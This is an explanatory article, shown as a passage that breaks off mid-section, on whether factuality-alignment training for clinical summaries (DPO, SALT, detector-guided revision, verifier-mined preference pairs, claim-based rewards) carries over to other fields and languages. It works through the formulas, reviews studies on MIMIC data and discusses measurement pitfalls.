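# Generalisation of factuality alignment from clinical summarisation to other fields and languages

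## What factuality alignment is and what it would mean for it to transfer

Factuality alignment is training that makes a language model produce fewer hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the model's source does not support. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text piece by piece, and this process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is correct.

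Several research groups developed their methods on English hospital records, where an invented diagnosis or drug can harm patients. Whether the benefit would carry over to contracts, news reports or Spanish hospital notes depends a good deal on what "carry over" means.

### Summarising a hospital stay

Clinical summarisation is the task of condensing the file that builds up during a patient's hospital stay, which includes nurses' and physicians' notes, heart traces and radiology reports. The result is often a discharge summary, the document that the hospital writes when the patient leaves. The research data can come from a single hospital. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, used MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from more than 40,000 patients of one medical centre in Massachusetts.

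Here is an invented note, far shorter than a real one:

> Man, 71. Came in with fever and cough. Chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Started antibiotics by drip. Day 2: left calf swollen, doctor orders ultrasound. Day 4: fever gone, goes home.

And here is a summary that a model might write:

> A 71-year-old man came in with pneumonia and received antibiotics. An ultrasound of his left leg showed no clot. He went home on day 4.

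The first and last sentences follow from the note. The middle one does not, because the note shows that a doctor ordered an ultrasound but contains no result, nor any sign that the scan took place. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, a summary containing the words "leg ultrasound negative" with no support in the source. Such a sentence is hard to catch because it is what a reader would expect to see.

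Real discharge summaries, however, often go beyond the earlier notes. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had a language model break 200 physician-written summaries into 33,522 separate facts and look for each fact in the earlier notes. Only 18.8% had identifiable support there. The other 81.2% may still be correct, since the physician may have spoken to the patient, settled the follow-up plan that morning, or drawn a conclusion that no earlier note spelled out. But this complicates training, because physicians' own summaries are the obvious choice of good examples for a model.

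### Faithful is not the same as true

Faithfulness is a summary's agreement with its source text. World factuality is a statement's agreement with what is true, whether or not anyone supplied a source. The ultrasound sentence is unfaithful, but it may be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, includes a starker case. The statement that water is odourless counts as a hallucination there, although it is common knowledge, because it contradicts a source passage in which water has a smell. A summary can also be faithful and false, as it would be if a nurse had typed 17 for 71 and the summary described a 17-year-old.

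Usage is not settled. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reserves "hallucination" for conflict with the user's input or the training data and treats truth about the world as a separate problem. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless one knows whether the text was checked against a document or against facts about the world.

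Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally, for question answering. Let $a$ be a model's answer, $c$ any single claim in it, and $R$ the reference text. Write $R \models c$ when $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ when $R$ contradicts it. Each criterion returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

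$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

A plain correct answer meets both criteria, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added fails both. A correct answer with a true detail that is missing from $R$ is factually correct but unfaithful. This difference affected results when Valjakka and colleagues used language models to judge 900 answers that humans had labelled for factual correctness. Most of the models agreed better with the human labels when prompted to judge correctness than when prompted to judge support.

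The distinction matters for transfer because the two properties seem to require different things. Checking each sentence against a supplied text could be a general habit. A model that acquired it on hospital notes might well apply it to leases, because the operation is much the same. Medical knowledge doesn't carry over in this way, since learning more about antibiotics teaches a model nothing about tax law.

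The distinction between faithfulness and world factuality is not sharp. Comparing a summary with its source takes some knowledge of the field, if only to recognise that "myocardial infarction" in the note supports "heart attack" in the summary. And a model could improve its world factuality without learning any new facts, by holding back when it is unsure, and that habit might also transfer. The distinction therefore suggests that faithfulness should transfer more easily, but experiments are needed to test this.

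### How the training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains the model to imitate example outputs. For clinical summaries, each example pairs a note with a physician's summary. One weakness of SFT is that it doesn't weight errors by how serious they are. Mishra and colleagues explain that a hallucination and a minor grammatical slip have the same impact on the final loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

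The figures from Dua and colleagues suggest a second weakness. If physicians' summaries contain many facts that are not in the notes, a model that imitates them may learn to state things it cannot infer from its input. Results from Seethakantha and colleagues are consistent with this. In their test set, clinicians counted 29 hallucinations from a model given only instructions, and 57 from the same model after SFT on clinicians' summaries. The model also wrote more fluently after SFT.

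Most factuality alignment therefore adds examples of what to avoid. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. For the invented note, the better summary might contain "a doctor ordered an ultrasound of his left leg" and the worse one "an ultrasound of his left leg showed no clot"; the two would otherwise be identical.

Clinicians can decide which output is better, but their time is expensive, so researchers often use a checker, an automatic system that judges whether a statement is supported. Checkers vary widely in design, and Seethakantha and colleagues tried two. MedCAT links the medical terms in the note and the summary to biomedical vocabularies and flags those without a match. The other checker is a language model with a prompt that lists types of error, such as an unsupported procedure or medication.

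When there is no source document, checkers usually assess an answer claim by claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used such a checker, VeriScore. A language model splits a long answer into claims, a web search collects evidence for each one, and a language model classifies each claim as supported by the evidence or not. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

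### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to train on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score outputs and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model. For any output $y$ it takes a log-ratio, written $h(y)$ here, of the output's probability now to its probability before training:

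$$h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \text{average over all pairs of } -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the input, here the hospital note, while $y_w$ is the better output ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the worse one ("l" for loser).
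- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss, a single number for the whole set of preference pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood before DPO began.
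- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference; a higher $\beta$ keeps it closer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Each log-ratio compares the model now with the model before. Suppose that some way into training the log-ratio for the better summary is $+2$, so the model gives that summary $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its original probability. Suppose the log-ratio for the worse summary is $-3$, so its probability has fallen to about a twentieth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$, the margin, is

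$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$$

Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. At the start of training both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the model has made progress on this pair. The pair also pushes the model less than before, because the strength of the push is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks badly.

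The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same margin and the same loss, even though the better summary would have become less probable than it was before training.

### What the model learns from the pairs

The formula contains two outputs and a label, but no term for factual accuracy, so the model can lower the loss through any feature that separates the better outputs from the worse ones. Such features include support by the source, length, vagueness and frequent use of medical phrases.

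Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, paired reference answers, marked as better, with a model's own answers, marked as worse. In about two thirds of the pairs, the answer marked as worse agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of those correct answers along with the wrong ones, and accuracy did not improve. Human preference labels have a related defect, because people do not always prefer the more factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds binary factuality labels to DPO to correct for this.

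How strong can a shortcut get? Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked it out for the case where one fixed model writes all the better outputs and another writes all the worse ones. Take a surface feature $f$, such as the use of bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the first writer's outputs with that feature and $p_r$ the share for the second writer. If the two write independently, someone who looks only at $f$ can pick the better output with accuracy

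$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If bullet points appear in 80% of one writer's outputs and 30% of the other's, checking only for bullet points gives 75% accuracy. The clinical pairs of Mishra and colleagues are partly like this, because the better summary came from a physician and the worse one was ChatGPT's edit of it. The edit keeps some of the physician's style, so the formula does not strictly apply, but authorship still matches the label in every pair.

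Collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not fix this problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) finds that DPO relies on an irrelevant feature, however large the sample, if that feature predicts the winner in the distribution or correlates with a relevant feature that does. The paper's mathematical analysis covers a simplified type of model, but its experiments with real language models suggest the same conclusion.

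The best-documented shortcut in factuality work is length. Removing false statements shortens an answer, so the more factual output in a pair tends to be shorter, and Chen and colleagues found that DPO on such pairs produces much shorter answers. They then kept only pairs with lengths within about 10% of each other. After SFT and DPO on the filtered data, average factual precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8% and the answers stayed detailed, but a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

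Answers can also become less relevant. When the same team asked a model from an early reinforcement learning run who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

Curci and colleagues note that surface shortcuts are often specific to a field. A model that has learned to favour certain clinical phrases will gain nothing from them when it summarises a contract. Brevity is more misleading because it works in every field. A model that learned to say less about hospital notes will also say less about contracts, and will make fewer errors there. A simple error count can't distinguish this from a general habit of checking the source.

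### Three kinds of transfer

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of factuality training on clinical notes, states in its limitations section that adaptation to other domains "remains unexplored", and leaves other domains and languages to future work. Two years later, Seethakantha and colleagues wrote much the same about their own method, and added that it had not been tried on other types of medical note. Transfer can mean at least three things here, and a method may transfer in one sense but not the others.

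Model transfer means that a model trained in one field or language is more factual in another without further training. One way to test this is to have a model trained on hospital notes summarise a lease, then count the unsupported statements in the summary. This is the most demanding sense of transfer and the most useful, since people working in other fields and languages would not have to do their own training.

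Recipe transfer means that the same training procedure works when repeated with data from the new field or language. The hospital model might be useless on leases, while a second model trained the same way on pairs of lease summaries does well. Recipe transfer would be enough for a law firm with its own documents and a training budget.

Checker transfer means that a checker keeps its accuracy in the new setting. It is easy to overlook because the other two kinds of transfer involve it. A recipe built on MedCAT cannot be reused unchanged for leases, because a biomedical vocabulary has no entry for a break clause. Someone must first find a substitute, whose quality then limits how well the recipe works. The checker often measures the outcome as well, so one that works badly in Hindi may show a false gain or miss a real one.

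Factuality alignment could transfer to a new field or a new language. A new field changes the subject matter, the vocabulary and often the type of document. A new language may leave the medical content the same but change the wording and how well the underlying model reads and writes. There is no obvious reason why a method that works after one change should also work after the other, so Spanish hospital notes and English leases are different tests.

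### Measuring how much transfers

Model transfer comes in degrees, so it helps to have a number. The transfer ratio is the gain on a target field from training elsewhere, divided by the gain from training on the target field itself. Let $e_0$ be the error rate on the target field before any factuality training, $e_{\text{else}}$ the rate after training elsewhere, and $e_{\text{target}}$ the rate after training on the target field:

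$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{e_0 - e_{\text{else}}}{e_0 - e_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose 20% of a model's statements about leases are unsupported. Training on hospital notes lowers this share to 15%, and training on leases lowers it to 10%. The ratio is $5/10 = 0.5$, so training on hospital notes achieved half the reduction that training on leases did. If training on the target field helps, a ratio of 0 means that training on another field had no benefit, and a negative ratio means that it increased the share of unsupported statements.

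Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a measure of this form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from weak ones and reported the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

Ratios like this are unreliable when the denominator is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an example with a related measure, the Transferability Index. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain on mathematics, the field it was trained in, and expresses the result as a percentage. One fine-tuned model scored $+741.5$ on other reasoning tasks, largely because its gain in mathematics was modest and its score on a single planning benchmark was 69.3,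 up from the original model's 10.7. The model got worse on two of the other three benchmarks in the group, and without the planning benchmark its index would be about $-25$.

The transfer ratio is also sensitive to the starting point. Suppose a model makes 4 errors in 100 statements about leases, and 3 after training on leases. The ratio is 1 if training on hospital notes also leaves 3 errors and 0 if it leaves 4, so one error makes the difference between full transfer and none. The ratio is also misleading when training on the target field barely works, because almost any gain from training on another field then looks large by comparison.

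Shorter answers inflate the ratio, and this is harder to spot. Suppose lease summaries contain 20 statements each, 4 of them unsupported, a rate of 20%. Training on leases keeps the length at 20 and leaves 2 unsupported statements, a rate of 10%. Training on hospital notes shortens the summaries to 8 statements, 1 of them unsupported, a rate of 12.5%. The transfer ratio compares the drops in percentage points and is $7.5/10 = 0.75$. Computed from error counts instead, it is $3/2 = 1.5$, as if training on hospital notes improved lease summaries more than training on leases does. But training on hospital notes also cut the number of supported statements from 16 to 7. A transfer ratio is therefore hard to trust without the number of correct statements, which Chen and colleagues report for every model they train.

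## Training experiments on clinical summaries

Factuality alignment seems to reduce hallucinations in summaries of hospital notes. The size of the reduction is less certain, because most of the experiments are small and the estimates vary a good deal with the judge and the set of patients.

### Cleaning the examples

The simplest remedy is to keep SFT and correct the examples. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, started from 100 plain-language summaries that doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had written for their patients. The source text for each summary was the Brief Hospital Course, a section of the record that describes the hospital stay for other clinicians. Two medical students marked everything in the summaries that this section did not support and found 286 hallucinations,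 almost three per summary. Most were probably not mistakes, but SFT teaches a model to imitate unsupported details like these.

The team then removed or replaced the marked passages by hand and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on either the original or the cleaned set. On 20 new hospital stays, the model produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the original set and 1.55 after training on the cleaned set. Length and the number of missing key facts hardly differed, so shorter or less complete summaries do not explain the improvement.

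This method requires annotators (36 hours each, in this case) but no checker, and a law firm could apply it to leases. However, the choice of model mattered more than the data cleaning. GPT-4, given instructions but no examples, produced 0.45 hallucinations per summary.

### Learning from synthetic edits

Some clinicians already correct notes drafted by software, and each draft forms a natural preference pair with its corrected version. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained on such corrections and also tried their method on news articles. However, real edits are scarce. The team had 215 edited notes from ten physicians, and privacy law makes such data hard to collect.

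In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stand in for the clinician. They used 5,000 MIMIC-III notes to train two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, both dated now. The main procedure makes a good summary worse:

1. GPT-4 receives a hospital note and the physician's summary.
2. It lists edits that would damage the summary. Each edit either adds a detail that diagnosis and treatment do not require or omits one that they do.
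3. It rewrites the summary accordingly, with at most five extra words.
4. The physician's version becomes the better output of the pair and the damaged version the worse one.

In a second procedure, which works in the opposite direction, a small fine-tuned model writes a summary, GPT-4 repairs it, and the repaired version is used as the better output.

The definition in step 2 is odd because neither kind of edit has to make the summary false. In one example, the physician had listed symptoms that should send the patient back for urgent care. GPT-4 deleted "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" from the list and added a mention of anaemia. A doctor who reviewed the edits labelled the deletions as hallucinations and the addition as harmless. The deletions could be dangerous, but they put no unsupported statement into the summary. Pairs like this teach a model what to include at least as much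 as they teach it to avoid unsupported statements.

One doctor and two medical students checked the edits on ten samples. They judged that 72% of GPT-4's omissions damaged the summary as intended, against 35% of its additions. Their agreement on these labels was poor, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did agree that the damaged summaries were worse overall, and preferred them only 7% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's repaired version to the small model's original only 27% of the time, so in their judgement most of those pairs labelled the worse summary as the better one.

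### The SALT loss

Mishra and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO and with SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), which Yao and colleagues had designed for edits. When two summaries differ by a few words, DPO rewards most of the text in one and penalises the same text in the other. SALT first lines the summaries up word by word and then treats three groups of words differently:

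$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\alpha_1 \sum_{t \in K} \log p(t) \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t \in W} \log p(t) \;-\; \alpha_3 \sum_{t \in L} \log\big(1 - p(t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to word $t$, given the note and the words before it. $K$ contains the words that both summaries share, $W$ the words found only in the better one, and $L$ the words found only in the worse one. The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set how much each group counts. (*SYNFAC-EDIT* prints the last term with the opposite sign, which would make the unwanted words more likely. The form above matches the stated aim.)

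Yao and colleagues give the example of a draft, "patient takes one aspirin daily", corrected to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The shared words are "patient" and "aspirin". Training makes "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" more likely, and "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely. If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.9, that word adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss, before weighting. At a probability of 0.1, it adds only about 0.1. The loss therefore mainly penalises unwanted words to which the model still gives a high probability.

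SALT works only if the original and edited summaries line up. GPT-4's edits left most of each summary intact, while GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences. GPT-2 trained with SALT on GPT-3.5's edits won only 44% of its comparisons with plain SFT.

### What the edits achieved

The table below shows the results with GPT-4's edits. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the physician's summary, and UMLS-F1 measures overlap in medical terms. G-Eval is GPT-4's rating of factual consistency on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which human reviewers found the summary more factual than the SFT model's.

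| Model | Pairs | Training | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | G-Eval | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | SFT | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | damaged | DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2 | damaged | SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |
| GPT-2 | repaired | DPO | 34.30 | 33.64 | 4.34 | 72% |
| GPT-2 | repaired | SALT | 36.95 | 34.35 | 4.48 | 74% |
| Llama 2 | none | SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
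| Llama 2 | damaged | DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama 2 | damaged | SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 | 6.82 | 74% |
| Llama 2 | repaired | DPO | 34.92 | 32.95 | – | – |
| Llama 2 | repaired | SALT | 34.70 | 32.04 | – | – |

I would not lean hard on the automatic scores.

ROUGE-L and UMLS-F1 compare a model's summary with the physician's summary, not with the note, so a model could raise both scores by imitating the physician's statements that the note does not support. G-Eval scores summaries with GPT-4, which also wrote the edits, so its scores may be biased.

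The human comparisons are better evidence, but they come from two medical students who reviewed only 50 summaries, with no ties allowed. If each percentage is based on 50 comparisons, 60% means 30 wins and 20 losses, and chance alone would produce 30 or more wins about one time in ten. Results above 70% are unlikely to be due to chance.

The last two rows matter most for transfer. Training on repaired summaries helped GPT-2 but left Llama 2 well below its own SFT baseline, even though both models used the same pairs on the same notes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a small model's output were too simple to teach Llama 2 anything. The "better" summaries may also have been worse than what Llama 2 already wrote. Either way, a recipe can fail to transfer between models even when the field and language stay the same.

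### Letting a detector guide the revisions

Seethakantha and colleagues got pairs by having the model revise its own summaries instead of having a stronger model edit them. In their method, HDSR (hallucination detection-guided self-refinement), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes a summary, a detector marks suspicious passages, and the model rewrites those passages using the source. The cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a fixed limit.

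HDSR-PL, where PL stands for preference learning, uses the first drafts and their revisions as training data. DPO trains the model to prefer the revised summary to the first draft. The trained model then writes a single draft without a detector, so it takes less compute to run.

The test used the benchmark that Hegselmann and colleagues had built from 20 hospital stays, and clinicians counted the errors. Their breakdown by type, condensed here, is more revealing than the totals:

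| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Unsupported | Contradicted by the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision guided by a prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on MedCAT-guided pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training nearly halved the total number of errors, but contradictions stayed at 8. This is strange, because revision guided by MedCAT removed almost all the contradictions and none of the excess unsupported statements. A model that only learned to imitate those revisions should have contradicted the source less often.

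The training pairs may have differed from the revisions in the test, or DPO may have picked up some other difference between drafts and revisions, such as the revisions having fewer specific details. A model that had learned to check the source in general, which is the habit most likely to transfer, would presumably make fewer errors of both kinds. Clinicians' relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, which counts against the idea that the model just said less, but the paper doesn't report summary lengths or numbers of correct statements.

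The best result also came from a surprisingly poor detector, MedCAT. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of its flags matched a hallucination that annotators had marked. In HDSR the model can keep a flagged passage if the source supports it, so the model may be doing most of the checking itself.

The counts are also small. If errors occurred independently, two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as that between 29 and 15 in about one comparison in twenty, and more often if errors cluster in difficult cases. Among the other models, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 26 hallucinations to 13, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with less room to improve, fell only from 15 to 13. A single clinician did the counting in both cases. GPT-5 with prompting alone had 36, so a more capable model does not guarantee a lower count.

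### Mining pairs with a noisy verifier

HDSR-PL lacks a control that would separate the effect of the detector from the effect of DPO itself. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. Its method, VERI-DPO, also explicitly guards against short, vague summaries.

The team took 72 patients from MIMIC-III and drew 30 extracts from each patient's record. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight candidate summaries per extract. A verifier, a medical language model fine-tuned on clinicians' labels, compared every claim with passages from the patient's record and sorted the claims into "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" here means that the record contradicts the claim, so an invented ultrasound result would normally be "Not Addressed".

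Each candidate $y$ receives a utility score:

$$U(y) = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2dn - 2m$$

The terms $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is their total. The term $d$ is the fraction of duplicated content, and $m$ is the number of phrases about the model's task instead of the patient.

Suppose one candidate makes 12 claims without repetition, 10 supported and 2 unaddressed. It scores $10 - 1 + 3 = 12$. A second makes 12 claims, with 7 supported, 4 contradicted and 1 unaddressed, and scores $7 - 12 - 0.5 + 3 = -2.5$. A third makes only 5 claims, all supported, and scores $5 + 1.25 = 6.25$. The third has no errors but scores lower than the first because it makes fewer claims.

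Two candidates become a preference pair only if they pass four filters:

- Their utilities differ by at least 2.
- Their numbers of claims differ by at most 6.
- The better one has at most two claims that the verifier labels as contradicted, and at most one of those is a high-confidence flag.
- The worse one has at least one high-confidence flag.

Even among the high-confidence flags, about seven in ten were false alarms (precision about 0.29), and these flags missed most real contradictions (recall 0.18). A flagged claim was still more likely than average to be a contradiction, since only about 8% of all claims were. Comparing whole summaries makes better use of this weak signal than trusting any single flag. In the 1,513 pairs left after filtering, the verifier labelled an average of 0.48 claims as contradicted in the better summary and 4.77 in the worse one.

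The control experiment used the same prompts and candidates but picked two candidates at random and labelled one of them "better" at random. GPT-4o, which played no part in training, judged 11.6% of the untrained model's claims contradicted. The rate fell to 10.2% after training on random pairs and 7.4% after training on the verifier's pairs, each averaged over three runs. Most of the gain therefore came from the verifier, not from DPO itself. When the team dropped the controls on length and repetition, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.6%, and the summaries repeated themselves more and contained fewer supported claims.

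The main VERI-DPO model, which the team selected on separate development patients, did slightly better than those averages. Its rate was 6.4% on 20 held-out patients, and its summaries were longer, averaging 14.6 supported claims instead of 12.0. In 100 blinded assessments, two researchers in clinical text generation judged VERI-DPO more faithful 56 times and the original model 18 times. Neither was a practising clinician, but these results are still the most convincing evidence so far that a clinical model can become more faithful without saying less.

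### From MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV

Liu and colleagues then tested the model without further training on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later collection of records. They fixed the patients, prompts and analysis before seeing any results, so they could not have tuned the model to the test.

| Claims contradicted by the record | MIMIC-III, 20 patients | MIMIC-IV, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by GPT-4o | 11.6% → 6.4% | 11.17% → 10.22% |
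| Judged by the training verifier | 10.7% → 1.9% | 1.94% → 0.93% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, training reduced contradicted claims by 45% on MIMIC-III and 9% on MIMIC-IV. The transfer ratio is unknown because its denominator is the gain from training on MIMIC-IV, and nobody trained a model on that dataset. Using the MIMIC-III gain as a crude substitute gives $0.95/5.2 \approx 0.18$.

The confidence intervals for the two gains are far apart, so chance does not explain the drop. However, the MIMIC-IV summaries were also only about half as long, and the team selected the evidence differently. Unaddressed claims fell from 7.16% to 4.82%, a larger decrease than for contradicted claims, so the headline figure somewhat understates how much of the improvement carried over.

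The verifier and GPT-4o gave the original model similar error rates on MIMIC-III, but on MIMIC-IV GPT-4o found nearly six times as many contradictions as the verifier in the same claims. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two judges' absolute rates, but a gap that appears on only one dataset suggests that at least one judge behaves differently there. This may cast doubt on whether checkers transfer even between datasets in the same field.

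This was an easy test because both collections come from Beth Israel, so the notes are likely to share templates, abbreviations and local phrasing. The main difference is that the MIMIC-IV patients came later. Success would have been weak evidence that the training works for a hospital in another city, and no evidence that it works for leases. The small gain is more informative, because if most of the benefit can disappear within one hospital, there is little reason to expect it to persist after a larger change.

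### Rewarding supported claims directly

Reinforcement learning uses a score for each output instead of preference pairs. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. They scored the notes with DocLens, which works claim by claim like VeriScore but checks against the conversation instead of the web. They used GPT-4o for the checking.

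DocLens computes two rates. Precision, $P$, is the share of supported claims, as before. Recall, $R$, is the share of claims in the conversation that the note contains. The reward combines them:

$$\text{reward} = 10 \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A very short note may have perfect precision, but its recall will be low and so will its reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples three notes per conversation and compares each reward with the average of the three. If the rewards are 8, 7.5 and 7, the first note becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle one has no effect. One variant set any reward below 6 to 0. This cut training time by a third and changed the results very little.

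On held-out conversations from the training collection, the share of unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1%. On ACI-Bench, a separate set of medical conversations that the model had not trained on, it fell from 11.4% to 9.2%. Recall, or how much of the conversation the summaries included, rose by 4.6 points on the first set and 4.4 on the second. The gain in recall therefore carried over almost completely, but the reduction in unsupported claims was less than half as large. The model started with a lower share of unsupported claims on ACI-Bench, which may partly explain the smaller reduction.

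DocLens supplied both the reward and these measurements, so a second judge is important. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes on ACI-Bench for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them, but it was almost evenly split on factuality. The abstract's claim of a higher preference in factuality is therefore too strong.

Other teams have changed the reward. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition system whose reward was an F1 score over medical concepts, the same combination of precision and recall. Unlike the DocLens formula, this kind of reward is tied to medicine.

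### One hospital, and mostly one language

*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) adapted the two DocLens measures for notes on Thai consultations and added rewards for extracting facts and ranking their clinical importance. The team trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on synthetic conversations that a language model had generated from real Thai notes. The trained model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, in factual precision and beat it in completeness. This is evidence that the training method transfers to another language, but not that a trained model does, since the team built new Thai training data and validated the judges with physicians.

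The other clinical studies used English text, and Hegselmann, Mishra, Seethakantha, Liu and their colleagues all took their notes from Beth Israel. Four studies that agree are normally stronger evidence than one, but these results could all depend on peculiarities of one hospital's notes, such as unusual tidiness or phrases its doctors favour, which none of the four studies would reveal.

The methods also cover only a few types of error. *SYNFAC-EDIT* has two kinds of edit, VERI-DPO has three labels, and the benchmark from Hegselmann and colleagues has eleven. Even eleven are not really enough for clinical text. In the 100 model-written summaries, the most common label, with 44 of 114 cases, was "unsupported word", a catch-all for errors that fit none of the specific types.

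Some of these lists would transfer to other fields more easily than others. "Supported" and "contradicted" mean the same for a lease as for a hospital note, so a legal team could keep VERI-DPO's labels and replace only the verifier. *SYNFAC-EDIT* defines a harmful edit by what diagnosis and treatment require, so someone would have to decide on an equivalent standard for contracts. None of these teams had a clinically trained model summarise non-clinical text, so their experiments don't show whether the models themselves transfer beyond medicine.

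## Experiments that train on one subject and test on another

Several teams outside medicine have trained a model on one subject and tested it on another without further training. None trained on hospital notes and tested on leases, but some came fairly close, for example by training on biographies and testing on medical definitions, or by training on an exercise with lists of names and testing on clinical reports. The training usually reduces errors on the new subject, but by less than training on that subject would, and part of the reduction comes from shorter answers.

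### Biographies, plots and medical terms

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) reports the most systematic tests. The models wrote biographies, plot summaries of books and films, and definitions of medical terms such as "lymphogranuloma venereum". They worked from memory, with no source text, so the experiment measures world factuality, checked against Wikipedia.

The training was SFT on cleaned-up versions of the model's own answers:

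1. The model writes ten answers to each training question.
2. A second language model splits each answer into single claims.
3. A filter removes the claims that it classifies as false.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new answer. If no claims remain, a refusal takes the answer's place.
5. The original model trains on the new answers.

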